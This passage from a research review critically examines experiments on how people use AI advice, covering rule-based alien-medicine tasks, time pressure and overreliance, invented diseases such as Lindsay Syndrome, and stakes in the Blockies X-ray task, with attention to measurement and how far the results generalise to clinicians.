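The names themselves may have been a problem. In one decision set by Narayanan and colleagues, an alien that was "checking the news or coughing" counted as "windy". CIA is a useful unit for someone who has already heard of the CIA, but participants start the experiment without knowing that coughing means "windy", so they have to look up the definition and then suppress the word's ordinary meaning. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) discusses an experiment on logic programs that defined family relations such as grandfather and ancestor, and concludes that intermediate concepts make a set of rules easier to understand only if they mean something to the user. Encouraging participants to think of meaningful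 names for the concepts had not helped.

The participants also had little chance to benefit from learning a name. Each named chunk appeared only twice in its decision set, and the next alien came with new rules. A doctor has used a term like "low blood pressure" for years and does not need to look up its definition. Inventing the concepts excluded prior knowledge from the experiment, but that knowledge makes a concept quick to use. The advice to avoid named concepts is therefore the finding least likely to hold for clinicians. Lage and colleagues propose testing whether it still applies when the concepts are familiar or appear more often.

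### How far the two stories agree

Lage and colleagues found 21 effects that were significant in at least one story. Of these, 19 had 95% confidence intervals on the same side of zero in both stories, and no effect clearly reversed. They take this as a sign that general principles for designing interpretable systems may exist.

The count is correct, going by their tables, but 13 of the 21 effects concern the kind of question, such as counterfactual questions being slower than simulation questions. Only eight concern the explanation, namely the effects of lines, output terms, chunks and implicit chunks on response time and on rated difficulty. All eight agree between the two stories, which would be very unlikely if the effects existed in only one of them. But the eight findings are not independent, because the same people supplied the times and the ratings. Lage and colleagues also point out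 that workers on Mechanical Turk may dislike slow questions, which lower their hourly pay.

The design also made the medicine and recipe results likely to agree. Lage and colleagues wrote one decision set for each combination of settings, sixteen in total, and gave the two versions the same logical structure. If the ten-line decision set were unusually confusing for some reason other than its length, it would have been just as confusing in both versions, and the effect would have looked consistent. Writing several decision sets for each combination would solve this problem, but testing more participants would not.

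Both stories also used aliens, the same screen layout, the same payment and the same pool of workers. Participants lost no more by misreading a prescription than by misreading a menu. The medical story may have felt different, because participants in the 2018 study gave it lower satisfaction ratings, and Narayanan and colleagues wonder whether people were more agitated about doing badly at it. But it did not require any medical knowledge. Agreement between the two versions is good evidence that the results don't depend on the words in the rules, but not that they would hold in a clinic, where the reader, the task and the consequences all change together.

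Other research gives mixed support to the idea of general principles. *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map* (Booth, Muise and Shah, 2019) studied logical explanations in three settings: highway driving, emergency triage and a game called chopsticks. The size of a formula affected comprehension, as the alien experiments would suggest, but so did the setting, and properties that researchers usually associate with interpretability were not strong predictors. The effect of setting doesn't strictly contradict Lage and colleagues, who allow that the size of an effect can change with the story. The results of another Lage paper, *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, are harder to reconcile with a universal rule. In that study, people's responses helped to select the model, and those responses tended to favor different measures of simplicity on different datasets.

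Because all three kinds of question agreed, with simulation questions giving the same ordering as the harder counterfactual ones, Lage and colleagues suggest that future studies could save money by using simulation questions alone. That is reasonable when choosing among questions that people can answer from the explanation, but it doesn't justify replacing a clinical decision with a simulation question. They also say that more research is needed on whether Mechanical Turk studies can stand in for studies with domain experts.

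### Explanations with nothing missing

The handwritten decision sets and the dictionary together contained everything needed for the answer, so participants could never catch the system making a mistake about the alien.

Lage and colleagues open their conference paper with a case that shows what the alien setting leaves out. Caruana and colleagues (2015) found that a model predicting complications of pneumonia associated asthma with a lower risk of death. The association was present in the data because hospitals treated pneumonia patients with asthma more aggressively, but it would be dangerous to conclude that those patients needed less care. People need to know something about asthma to be suspicious of that rule, but if it appeared in an alien's treatment plan, they would be correct to apply it.

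Explanations of real systems can also be inaccurate. A decision set may be the model itself, in which case it describes the model perfectly, or it may be an approximation of something more complicated, such as a neural network. The alien experiments cover only the first possibility. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses simulated feature attributions, which score how much each input contributed to a model's output. Participants had to predict the model's decisions, and less correct explanations did not always make their predictions worse. More people could state the model's actual rule when the explanations were fully correct, but some who predicted its decisions accurately still described the rule wrongly.

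Response time has a similar limitation. In *Fool Me Once?*, medical students and doctors took longer over each X-ray as the explanations became more complex, from 36.0 seconds with no explanation to 43.1 seconds with text and image explanations combined. This fits the general pattern in the alien experiments. But the students and doctors spent no more or less time on a case when the explanation was incorrect than when it was correct.

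## Alien prescriptions under time pressure

Swaroop and colleagues added advice from a sometimes incorrect AI to the alien puzzle from Lage and colleagues to study when the advice should be shown. People who see it before deciding can save time by accepting it, but may do so without checking. Requiring an answer first takes longer, but it makes people think about the case before they see the advice, and it reduced overreliance in earlier research. Because emergency room doctors need to be both quick and right, Swaroop and colleagues measured speed as well as accuracy, and tested whether time pressure changes which approach works better.

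### Solving one alien

The alien introduced earlier has five symptoms: thirst, vomiting, bloating, migraine and brain fog. Three of the eight rules in its treatment plan lead to intermediate symptoms, which the participant has to infer, and five lead to medicines.

| Conclusion | What the rule requires | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Broken bones | shortness of breath, seizures, brain fog or neck pain | Yes |
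| Fast heart rate | brain fog or slurred speech; and slurred speech, seizures or sleepiness; and bloating | No |
| Low blood pressure | seizures, shortness of breath, brain fog or confusion | Yes |
| Stimulants | shortness of breath, sleepiness or aching joints | No |
| Tranquilizers | migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure | Yes |
| Antibiotics | shortness of breath, aching joints, jaundice or confusion | No |
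| Vitamins | broken bones or seizures; and thirst; and vomiting or aching joints | Yes |
| Laxatives | neck pain, rash or jaundice; and slurred speech or rash | No |

Stimulants, antibiotics and laxatives all require symptoms the alien doesn't have, which leaves tranquilizers and vitamins. Prescribing tranquilizers relies on four observed symptoms: migraine, thirst, bloating, and brain fog, which is enough to infer low blood pressure. Prescribing vitamins, the second-best choice, relies on three: thirst, vomiting, and brain fog, which is also enough to infer broken bones.

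The AI recommended tranquilizers because of low blood pressure. A participant can check this with two rules, the one from brain fog to low blood pressure and the one from low blood pressure to tranquilizers, and skip the other six. But the recommendation alone lets participants skip most of those rules, because anyone who reads "tranquilizers" can go straight to the rule for tranquilizers, which already includes low blood pressure. The explanation adds only the claim that this alien has low blood pressure, which a careful participant still has to confirm.

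The explanation also gives no information about vitamins. If the AI had recommended vitamins because of broken bones, the same kind of check would have succeeded, and a participant who stopped there would have lost half a point. Swaroop and colleagues included second-best medicines because people can easily confirm that one medicine is correct without noticing that another is better. In their example of a hard puzzle, the best medicine uses relatively few of the alien's symptoms, so a participant has to rule out more alternatives to be sure of it.

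### Four conditions and two timers

Swaroop and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four conditions, with half as many people in the first as in each of the others:

- **No AI:** participants solved every puzzle alone.
- **AI before:** the recommendation and its explanation appeared together with the puzzle.
- **AI after:** participants gave an answer, then saw the recommendation and explanation and could change their minds.
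- **Mixed:** each puzzle came with one of these three arrangements, chosen at random.

Two on-screen timers created the time pressure. One counted down the time left in the participant's "medical shift". The other suggested 60 seconds for each alien, turned orange when 10 seconds remained and red at zero, and then counted into negative numbers. In the AI-after condition, participants got another 20 seconds to reconsider. Participants could exceed the suggested time without penalty. The per-alien timer was meant to spread the pressure evenly, since people who saw only the shift timer might relax at the start and rush at the end.

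The AI's average score follows from the points for the best, second-best and wrong medicines and how often it recommended each:

0.60 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.70

The AI's first two recommendations were always the best options, because early mistakes can make people distrust an AI for the rest of a study. Swaroop and colleagues adjusted the odds for later recommendations to keep the average at 0.70. A participant who accepted every recommendation unread would therefore score about 0.70, with an overreliance rate of 100%.

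### When the same people worked with and without timers

In the first experiment, 159 participants each worked four five-minute shifts, with timers on alternate shifts. Swaroop and colleagues had recruited 207 people, of whom 44 failed the practice puzzles. In each pair of figures in the table, the first is for shifts without timers and the second for shifts with them.

| Condition | Accuracy | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
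|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.58 / 0.59 | 63 / 41 | – |
| AI before | 0.74 / 0.72 | 48 / 39 | 51% / 56% |
| AI after | 0.75 / 0.75 | 65 / 56 | 37% / 42% |
| Mixed | 0.70 / 0.65 | 61 / 44 | 59% / 65% |

People were faster in the AI-before condition than in the AI-after condition, with or without timers. Participants in the mixed condition overrelied on the AI more than those in the AI-after condition, and when the timers were on they were also less accurate than either of the other two groups with AI help. Swaroop and colleagues' main prediction was that time pressure would increase overreliance in the AI-before condition, but the rise from 51% to 56% was not significant (*p* = 0.13).

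The design may have hidden the effect. People who began without timers worked differently on that first shift than on their later untimed shift, after they had experienced time pressure. They seem to have learned to work fast and kept doing so once the timers were gone. If so, many of the shifts labelled "no time pressure" came from people who were still hurrying.

### When different people worked with and without timers

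In the second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues gave each participant a single 20-minute shift, with timers either throughout or not at all. They recruited 403 people and analyzed data from 316.

| Condition | Accuracy | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 / 0.51 | 86 / 44 | – |
| AI before | 0.77 / 0.74 | 76 / 41 | 41% / 59% |
| AI after | 0.79 / 0.76 | 79 / 55 | 36% / 44% |
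| Mixed | 0.73 / 0.73 | 76 / 54 | 50% / 44% |

Without timers, the three conditions with AI help did not differ significantly in accuracy, speed or overreliance. With timers, people in the AI-before condition were faster and overrelied more than people in the other two. Their overreliance was 18 percentage points higher than that of people who had the same help without timers (*p* = 0.008). Untimed AI-before participants took 76 seconds per alien, compared with 48 in the first experiment, which supports the idea that earlier time pressure had made people in the first experiment hurry.

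Accuracy in the AI-before condition was only 0.03 lower with timers than without, partly because of the scoring. The AI gave less than the best advice on 40% of aliens, so the 18-percentage-point increase in overreliance means people accepted about seven more bad recommendations per hundred aliens. Half of the AI's bad recommendations were second-best medicines, which still earned half a point. Even if all seven aliens would otherwise have received the best medicine, average accuracy would have fallen by only about 0.05.

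Overreliance may not have been a mistake in this task, since participants had to treat as many aliens as they could in a shift. The typical AI-before participant with timers earned 0.74 points every 41 seconds, or about one point a minute. Someone who accepted every recommendation after ten seconds would have earned about four points a minute. Swaroop and colleagues recognize that relying on the AI can be worthwhile when it saves time, and conclude that AI-before help offered the better tradeoff under time pressure. That conclusion depends on how serious a wrong answer is. Participants lost one point for a wrong drug, and a hospital would not trade accuracy for speed at the same rate.

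Other experiments suggest that people in a hurry tend to stay with whatever came first. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes two, neither with medical experts. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI's prediction at the start of a task, and people moved further away from wrong predictions when they had more time. Cao and colleagues showed the AI's recommendation after people had given a first answer, and people were more likely to switch to it when they had more time. The AI-before result with the aliens fits this pattern. The AI-after result fits less well, because overreliance should have fallen with timers but rose slightly, though not significantly.

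Swaroop and colleagues also tested whether people rely on advice more when they see it less often, which they call a scarcity effect. Without timers, participants in the mixed condition overrelied on AI-before advice more than participants who always received it (*p* = 0.001). With timers, the two groups did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that time pressure had already raised overreliance and that scarcity added nothing.

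### Do some people always overrely?

Swaroop and colleagues ranked participants by overreliance and called the upper half "overreliers". In the second experiment, a participant's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten, both with timers (χ² = 16.1, 136 people) and without (χ² = 19.6, 130 people). If the groups were equal in size, these statistics imply that a little over two-thirds of people stayed in the same group, compared with half by chance. People may be more consistent than this, since most saw only about three to six bad recommendations in ten minutes, too few to measure anyone's overreliance precisely.

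Swaroop and colleagues take this as evidence of an underlying trait, but differences in skill at logic puzzles could produce the same pattern. Someone who finds the puzzles hard will accept more bad advice in both halves of the study, whatever they think of AI. The researchers describe their participants as equally expert, which is true of alien medicine but probably not of logic puzzles. None of the personality measures significantly predicted who would overrely on the AI.

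The less reliant half scored higher than both the AI alone and the people who worked without it, while the more reliant half did not beat both. Some of that gap comes from the grouping, because rejecting bad advice makes a person count as less reliant and usually raises their score. Swaroop and colleagues therefore also grouped people by their reliance in the first ten minutes and scored them on the last ten. The pattern held, except that the less reliant people in the untimed AI-before condition no longer clearly beat the people without AI (*p* = 0.06).

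Answering before seeing the advice may help the more reliant half of participants. On hard puzzles in the mixed condition with timers, they were 55% accurate when the advice came first and 70% accurate when it came after their own answer. The less reliant half gained little from answering first and took longer.

### Adapting the advice to the person

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, tested this idea with the alien task again, giving every participant a timer. To find a quick way to identify overreliers, they first ran an experiment with 147 participants that included probe questions, on which the AI's advice was deliberately wrong. Two probes classified people with 92% accuracy. The best probes were easy puzzles that showed the advice after participants had given a first answer, perhaps because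 anyone who had engaged with an easy puzzle would see that the advice was wrong.

The 92% is probably too high. In their introduction, Swaroop and colleagues describe it as predicting overreliance on later questions, but their methods define overreliers by all the questions in the first ten minutes, including the probes. A participant would have seen perhaps six or seven bad recommendations in that time, so two of the responses used to make the prediction also counted toward the total being predicted. The two-thirds figure from the earlier study, which used separate halves, is a better guide to how well early behavior predicts later behavior.

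The second experiment had 526 participants. After two probes, the system switched each person to one of four policies. The personalized policy gave overreliers advice before they answered if the AI was certain, and no advice if it was uncertain. Everyone else saw advice before answering, except on easy puzzles where the AI was certain, when they saw it after answering. The reversed policy gave each group the help designed for the other. Of the remaining two policies, one always showed advice first and the other chose the kind of help at random. The table gives participants' accuracy minus the AI's accuracy, followed by seconds per alien.

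| Policy | Overreliers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized | +0.03, 33 s | +0.05, 51 s |
| Reversed | −0.03, 38 s | +0.08, 40 s |
| Advice always first | −0.03, 31 s | +0.09, 44 s |
| Random | −0.10, 39 s | +0.09, 49 s |

Overreliers were significantly more accurate with the personalized policy than with any of the others. The choice of policy did not significantly affect other participants' accuracy, but the personalized policy made them slower than the reversed policy or advice that always came first. Across all participants, the personalized policy did not significantly improve accuracy.

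Even the benefit to overreliers depends on the generous assumption that the AI is uncertain exactly when its recommendation is wrong. The study's simulated AI met this condition by design, so the personalized policy withheld every wrong recommendation from the people most likely to accept it. Swaroop and colleagues acknowledge that a trained model may not estimate its uncertainty so well. A clinical system that is sometimes confidently wrong would pass those errors on to overreliers.

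The most useful result for interpreting the alien task may be an exploratory comparison of second-best and wrong advice. In the first of the two 2025 experiments, people outside the overrelier group accepted second-best medicines 58% of the time and wrong ones 22% of the time. They seem to have checked whether the recommended medicine was correct, but not whether there was a better one. A single overreliance rate combines this shortcut with blind acceptance, although the shortcut loses people half a point and blind acceptance can lose them a whole point.

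Whether people checked the advice also depended on what they saw early on. In the second experiment, people outside the overrelier group accepted wrong medicines 18% of the time under the random policy and 41% of the time under the personalized one. Some had learned to check the advice, while others ignored it or followed it blindly. These results are hard to reconcile with overreliance being a fixed trait, and Swaroop and colleagues now say it can vary with the task and the day.

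They also mention a further problem with using this method in a hospital, which is that doctors would know if a patient was fake. Buçinca and Gajos have since tested adaptive advice on a different task in which, according to Harvard's engineering school, people chose exercise for fictitious patients.

### What the explanation contributed

All these experiments presented the recommendation and the explanation together, so they tested the effects of whether and when people received advice. The data would look the same if people had overrelied just as much on a recommendation with no explanation.

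To measure the explanation's own effect, researchers would need to give some participants the recommendation without it, as Swaroop and colleagues suggest for future work. Naming an intermediate symptom gives people something specific to check, which might help them catch wrong medicines. It might also make second-best medicines more convincing, because they pass that check. The AI recommended the two kinds equally often, so these effects could cancel out in the overall rate, and researchers who reported only that rate could wrongly conclude that the explanation had no effect.

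Swaroop and colleagues also say that other forms of explanation may lead to different results. A highlighted region on an X-ray, for example, comes with no list of rules to check it against.

### A timer and an emergency room

The timers made people hurry, but it is doubtful that they reproduced the pressure of an emergency room, and only partly because no patient was in danger. Mastrianni and colleagues note that people under time pressure tend to rely on rules of thumb and on recognizing past experiences, as emergency doctors often do. Participants treating aliens had no such experience to draw on. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that participants may have used slow, deliberate reasoning throughout because each puzzle was new. If so, the timer made people do the same reasoning faster, whereas an emergency may lead a doctor to reason differently.

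Mastrianni and colleagues, including Gajos, imitated clinical decisions more closely. They recruited 35 surgeons, emergency doctors and other providers trained in trauma care, and gave them 12 cases based on real resuscitations of injured children. A voiceover described each patient for about a minute and a half while a clock counted down. The providers had until 30 seconds after the voiceover ended to decide whether the child needed interventions such as a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They worked either without AI support, with a display that summarized the patient's information, or with the same display plus recommendations, a quarter of which were wrong.

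The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendations as with no support (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). The summary alone had no significant effect, and adding recommendations to it made no significant difference. So AI advice can help experts in a hurry, as it helped the alien doctors. But every case had a time limit, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of time pressure.

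About half of the providers' first answers came before the voiceover had reached the physical examination findings. The recommendation appeared at the end, after providers had already made many of their decisions, although nobody had required a first answer. In the alien task, all the symptoms appear at once, so the researcher can decide whether advice comes before or after a first decision. In a resuscitation, information arrives piece by piece, so the same recommendation may come before one doctor's first decision and after another's.

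*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) is the better comparison for the effect of time pressure on experts. In that study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The experts relied on the AI significantly more when time was short, as the alien doctors did in the AI-before condition of the second experiment.

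The kind of harm differed, however. In about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone adopted a wrong answer from the AI. This was no more common under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger. The 7% is not comparable with the alien doctors' 59%, because Rosbach and colleagues had each expert's unaided answer for every image and could exclude cases in which the expert was already wrong.

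Estimating a percentage also allows people to follow advice partway. One standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If an expert first says 40%, the AI says 60% and the expert settles on 50%, the weight given to the AI's advice is 0.5. Someone choosing an alien's medicine can only accept or reject the advice, so small shifts toward the AI don't appear in the data. Rosbach and colleagues used a related regression and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate, and more so under time pressure. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Experiments with aliens can't detect this effect of experience, because all participants have only just learned how to treat the aliens.

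## Invented diseases in images: Lindsay Syndrome and Osteocuboid Degeneration

Participants treating aliens could check the AI's advice against rules on the screen. In image tasks, participants learn beforehand what the disease looks like, then look for it in each picture. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) uses an invented disease that anyone can diagnose by comparing two colors, so the AI's mistakes are easy to see. Johnson's X-rays of Blockies are harder to read, and people might benefit from help with them.

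Neither study tested AI explanations. Vicente and Matute compared people who saw an AI's diagnosis with people who worked alone. Johnson gave everyone the same kind of AI diagnosis and varied the stakes.

### A disease that anyone can see

Each picture in Vicente and Matute's task represents a tissue sample as a square of 2,500 cells, dark pink or light yellow, in random positions. For half of the participants, a sample with more dark cells than light ones was positive for Lindsay Syndrome. The other half learned the opposite rule. Samples were 20%, 30%, 40%, 60%, 70% or 80% dark. Participants had to classify five of six practice samples correctly before they could continue.

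The AI was fictitious. The researchers chose in advance whether the colored label above each sample would read "positive" or "negative". The labels were correct for five of the six kinds of sample and always wrong for the kind with 40% dark cells. Those samples have 1,000 dark cells and 1,500 light ones, so they are negative, but the AI labeled them positive. Vicente and Matute call the AI biased because it makes the same mistake on the same kind of case every time.

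In the first experiment, 169 psychology students classified 60 samples, ten of each kind. Of these students, 85 had help from an AI that was right on 50 of the 60 samples. None of the misleading samples appeared in the first ten trials, so that students would have some trust in the AI before it made a mistake. On average, students with the AI misclassified 2.21 of the ten misleading samples, compared with 0.69 for students without it (*p* < 0.001).

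With only two possible answers, every one of these errors is also an agreement with the AI, so overreliance was about 22%. The students who worked alone made the same mistake about 7% of the time, which leaves some 15 percentage points that the advice probably caused. (Vicente and Matute's table of error rates has slightly lower figures for this experiment, 19% and 6%.)

Vicente and Matute write that a large part of the assisted group reproduced the AI's bias, but students varied widely in how often they did so. The standard deviation was 3.17 on a scale from zero to ten, which is larger than the mean. Many students must have made few or none of these errors, while some followed the AI most of the time.

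### Errors that continued without the AI

The second experiment tested whether people would continue to make the errors after they stopped using the AI. Vicente and Matute recruited 199 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. One group classified 60 samples with the AI and then 25 without it. The other group worked without the AI throughout.

In the third experiment, all 197 participants classified 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it, but in different orders. Each set of 40 included ten misleading samples, so the AI was right only 75% of the time. The instructions and the screens indicated whether the AI was on.

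The table gives the percentage of errors on samples that were 40% dark.

| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI (85 people) | 22% | – |
| 1 | Alone (84) | 7% | – |
| 2 | AI, then alone (100) | 35% | 18% |
| 2 | Alone throughout (99) | 6% | 5% |
| 3 | AI, then alone (98) | 37% | 33% |
| 3 | Alone, then AI (99) | 7% | 37% |

In the second experiment, the error rate fell by about half when the AI was removed, but it was still more than three times the rate among people who had never had the AI. In the third, the drop at the changeover was small and not significant (*p* = 0.085). Almost all the errors were on the kind of sample that the AI got wrong. Error rates for the other kinds stayed at 5% or less, so participants had not simply become careless.

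Vicente and Matute consider two explanations. People who have relied on an AI may need time to start examining the samples for themselves again, or they may have learned a new way of classifying samples from the AI's labels. If the first explanation were enough on its own, errors should have declined as people got used to working without the AI, but in the third experiment they did not.

The second explanation also fits how people classified a new kind of sample. In the phases without the AI, Vicente and Matute included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the rule does not cover. Participants who had already used the AI called more of these positive, in line with the AI's error, than participants who had not. The averages were 2.91 versus 2.15 samples in the second experiment (*p* = 0.011) and 3.72 versus 2.65 in the third (*p* < 0.001).

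This is to be expected of people who had learned from the labels. The AI called samples positive at 40% dark and above and negative at 30% and below, exactly as if it had the right rule but the wrong cutoff. A half-dark sample falls between two kinds that the AI had always called positive, so someone who had learned the AI's cutoff would need to generalize only a little to call it positive too.

Vicente and Matute had expected people who worked alone to classify the half-and-half samples at random. The groups' averages were close to the 2.5 out of 5 that random guessing would produce, but their standard deviations were about 2, compared with 1.1 for five coin flips. This suggests that many people settled on one answer and repeated it instead of guessing each time. The AI seems to have influenced which answer people settled on.

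### Knowing that the AI makes mistakes

The third experiment also tested whether doing the task alone first would help people resist bad advice, but it did not. The group that started alone made few errors on the misleading samples before the AI was introduced, then did as badly as the group that had started with it. Unlike Swaroop and colleagues' AI-after condition, this design did not require participants to answer each case themselves before seeing the AI's advice.

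Noticing the AI's mistakes did not reliably prevent overreliance either. In the second experiment, 58% of the assisted participants said they had detected errors in the AI's advice. In the third, 81% of all participants did, yet that experiment had the highest rates of overreliance.

In the first two experiments, people who made more errors also rated the AI more helpful and accurate, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.64. Vicente and Matute take this as a sign that trust leads people to comply. But participants gave their ratings after the task, and someone who had accepted the wrong labels without noticing would naturally think the AI had done well. In the third experiment, the correlation was close to zero.

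In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) used the same disease to test whether a warning would help. In the first of three new experiments, 175 students all received the AI's labels. Before they began, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. The true error rate was one in six.

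| Information about the AI | Errors with AI | Errors after AI was removed |
|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" (64 people) | 13% | 7% |
| "80% correct" (52) | 20% | 13% |
| None (59) | 29% | 19% |

The averages are in the order that the researchers expected, and they conclude that stressing the risk of error works better than stressing accuracy, but their tests support a weaker conclusion. The only significant difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group given no information, on the last five misleading samples that people classified with the AI (*p* = 0.022). On those samples, the two ways of stating the accuracy did not differ detectably (*p* = 0.997). After the AI was removed, no groups differed significantly on either the misleading or the half-and-half samples.

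The people who read nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated afterwards that it had been wrong 22% of the time, which was closer to the truth than either of the other groups' estimates. But people can know roughly how often an AI fails without knowing which samples it fails on.

The two later experiments used a general warning that AI can be wrong or biased. Vicente and Matute report that the warning reduced the errors people adopted from the AI, but people who had the warning and the AI still made more errors than people who worked alone. So on a task that people can do well by themselves, working without AI was the best protection, though this option is less attractive when the task is hard.

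### How to make a sick Blocky

Johnson wanted a task that is easy to learn but hard to do well, and started from TWO4TWO, a set of computer-generated pictures of abstract animals built from eight blocks. Sixt and colleagues published it in 2022 to test whether explanations help people find biases in a model. The viewer has to tell animals with extended legs from those with retracted legs. Johnson found this too simple for anyone to need an AI, so the Blockies have several traits that matter at once.

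To create each Blocky, the program first assigns the animal a random subset of the four symptoms. It then draws a value for every trait, such as how far the spine bends, from a range of likely values that depends on whether the animal has the corresponding symptom and how severe it is. Finally, the graphics program Blender turns these values into a picture.

The symptoms are exaggerated forms of normal variation:

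- **Spine:** most Blockies bend a little, and a sick one may bend strongly.
- **Main bones:** these range from round to cube-shaped in healthy animals, and the symptom is an atypical shape.
- **Difference between bones:** the main and secondary bones usually differ somewhat in shape, and the symptom is a much larger difference.
- **Arms:** these are normally retracted so that the head shows, and the symptom is stretched arms with the head tucked back.

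A Blocky whose only symptom is a strongly bent spine is healthy. If its arms are stretched as well, it has Osteocuboid Degeneration. The participant has to judge four traits and count the symptoms, and one misjudged trait can change the diagnosis. In the Lindsay Syndrome task, the participant has to judge only one thing.

Johnson used a real AI, training MobileNetV2, a widely used image-recognition network, on 40,000 pictures of Blockies. It correctly diagnosed about 90% of 3,000 new pictures made with the same settings as its training pictures. For the experiment, Johnson changed the settings so that the animals turned and tilted further than in any training picture, and the model's accuracy fell to 69%.

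Medical AI can fail in a similar way when the patients or the equipment differ from those in its training data. Johnson chose the 40 X-rays for the experiment, and so still controlled how often participants saw a mistake. But the model made the mistakes, whereas Vicente and Matute wrote theirs.

### Raising the stakes with a story and a bonus

Johnson recruited 60 people on Prolific for £5 each, but the participant table lists only 52, with 24 in the low-stakes group and 28 in the high-stakes one. Participants read a tutorial and practiced on X-rays that came with both the AI's diagnosis and the true one. They then diagnosed 40 X-rays without the AI, followed by the same 40 in a different order with the AI's recommendations. People in pilot studies had not noticed that the X-rays were repeated.

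The groups differed in the story and in the money:

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| The disease | Mild, with simple, low-risk treatment | Life-threatening, with invasive and costly treatment |
| Largest bonus | £1.50 | £4.50 |
| Accuracy needed for part of the bonus | Over 60% | 75% |
| Accuracy needed for all of it | 75% | Over 90% |

The high-stakes group also read that a wrong diagnosis causes Blockies severe distress, and they saw on-screen reminders of this and of the bonus while they worked. At the end, Johnson told everyone about the deception and offered each of them the full £4.50.

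Two of the measures split the AI's recommendations into right ones and wrong ones:

healthy trust = correct recommendations followed / all correct recommendations

healthy distrust = wrong recommendations rejected / all wrong recommendations

Suppose a participant follows 21 of the 28 correct recommendations and rejects 3 of the 12 wrong ones. Her healthy trust is 75% and her healthy distrust is 25%. She has diagnosed 24 of the 40 Blockies correctly, or 60%. Because the AI was right on 70% of these X-rays, the measures combine into accuracy in a fixed way:

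accuracy = 0.7 × healthy trust + 0.3 × healthy distrust

Someone who follows every recommendation has perfect healthy trust, no healthy distrust and an accuracy of 70%. If healthy distrust falls by ten percentage points, accuracy falls by only three, so the change could easily go unnoticed in a study that reported only accuracy.

Both measures have names that suggest an attitude, but they are calculated only from participants' answers. A participant who flipped a coin for every X-ray would score about 50% on each. *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* (2026) describes appropriate trust as trusting an AI except when one notices or suspects an error. A participant flipping a coin neither trusts the AI nor notices or suspects errors.

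Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) use the term even more broadly in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*. They argue that people can be justified in distrusting a system, however well designed, if they have good reason to think someone is using it against their interests. This kind of distrust can't arise with Blockies, because nobody in the story would gain from a wrong diagnosis.

### More time and less healthy distrust

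Johnson predicted that higher stakes would increase people's accuracy and healthy distrust, since earlier research suggested that people put more effort into checking an AI when more depends on the answer. The high-stakes group took longer to decide, but it showed significantly less healthy distrust than the low-stakes group, accepting more of the AI's wrong diagnoses.

The bonus rules make this more surprising. A participant who copied the AI would be right 70% of the time, which earned part of the low-stakes bonus but none of the high-stakes one. The high-stakes group had to be more accurate than the AI to earn any bonus, and could have inferred this from the practice X-rays, where the AI was also right 70% of the time.

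One possible reason is that people who fear a serious mistake are less willing to trust their own judgment over the AI's, especially when they have only just learned the disease. Looking longer at a hard X-ray may also raise doubts without settling them. Either way, the result is a reason not to treat decision time as a sign that people are checking the advice. People under time pressure in the alien task decided faster and overrelied more in one condition, while in the Blockies task the slower group overrelied more.

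However, this result comes from one small study. Each person saw only 12 wrong recommendations, so a single answer changes that person's healthy distrust by more than eight percentage points. The high-stakes group also began with a slightly higher average score on a questionnaire about the tendency to trust (3.96 against 3.74 on a five-point scale). Chance could easily produce that gap, but a greater tendency to trust would lower healthy distrust.

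It is also unclear which part of the treatment mattered, because the story, the size of the bonus, the accuracy needed to earn it and the reminders all changed together. A very high target might discourage people, which is different from making them afraid of harming a patient. To separate these effects, a researcher could give one group the serious story with the easy-to-earn bonus and another the mild story with the hard-to-earn one.

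Like overreliance, healthy distrust is affected by mistakes people would have made without the AI. This matters more for Blockies than for tissue samples, which people working alone usually got right. Johnson's design makes it possible to correct for this, because every participant had already diagnosed the same X-rays alone. The formula for healthy distrust does not use those first answers, but they could be used to count only the X-rays that a person got right alone and then wrong with the AI. Rosbach and colleagues counted pathologists' errors this way.

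### What an explanation would add

Johnson's participants received information about the symptoms in a particular X-ray only during practice, when the screen listed the symptoms behind the true diagnosis. These lists taught them about the disease but didn't explain why the AI had reached its own diagnosis.

Later experiments with Lindsay Syndrome also gave participants no reasons for the AI's labels. The 2026 warnings described only how often the AI fails in general. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), a further study with physicians, again used labels without reasons.

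In either task, researchers could add a group that sees an explanation with the AI's diagnosis. In the tissue task, the explanation's effect would probably depend on its wording. Suppose the AI calls a sample positive because "at least 35% of the cells are dark". This describes the AI's behavior accurately, and a participant who remembers that the disease requires a majority of dark cells can see that the AI is using the wrong rule. The explanation "most of the cells are dark" would be false and could make the wrong label more convincing. Because a fictitious AI has no reasoning to report, the researchers would have to write the explanation themselves, and they could test both versions.

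The Blockies raise a different difficulty. Researchers often explain an image model by highlighting the regions that influenced it, but Johnson points out that this may not show why those regions matter. If the highlight covers a bone, the model may have responded to the bone's shape, to how much it differs from its neighbors, or to something irrelevant to the disease. A list such as "bent spine, stretched arms" would be easier to check, because the participant could look at each trait in turn. But a network that only outputs "sick" or "healthy" doesn't produce such a list, and a list that a researcher added afterwards might not describe what the network had done.

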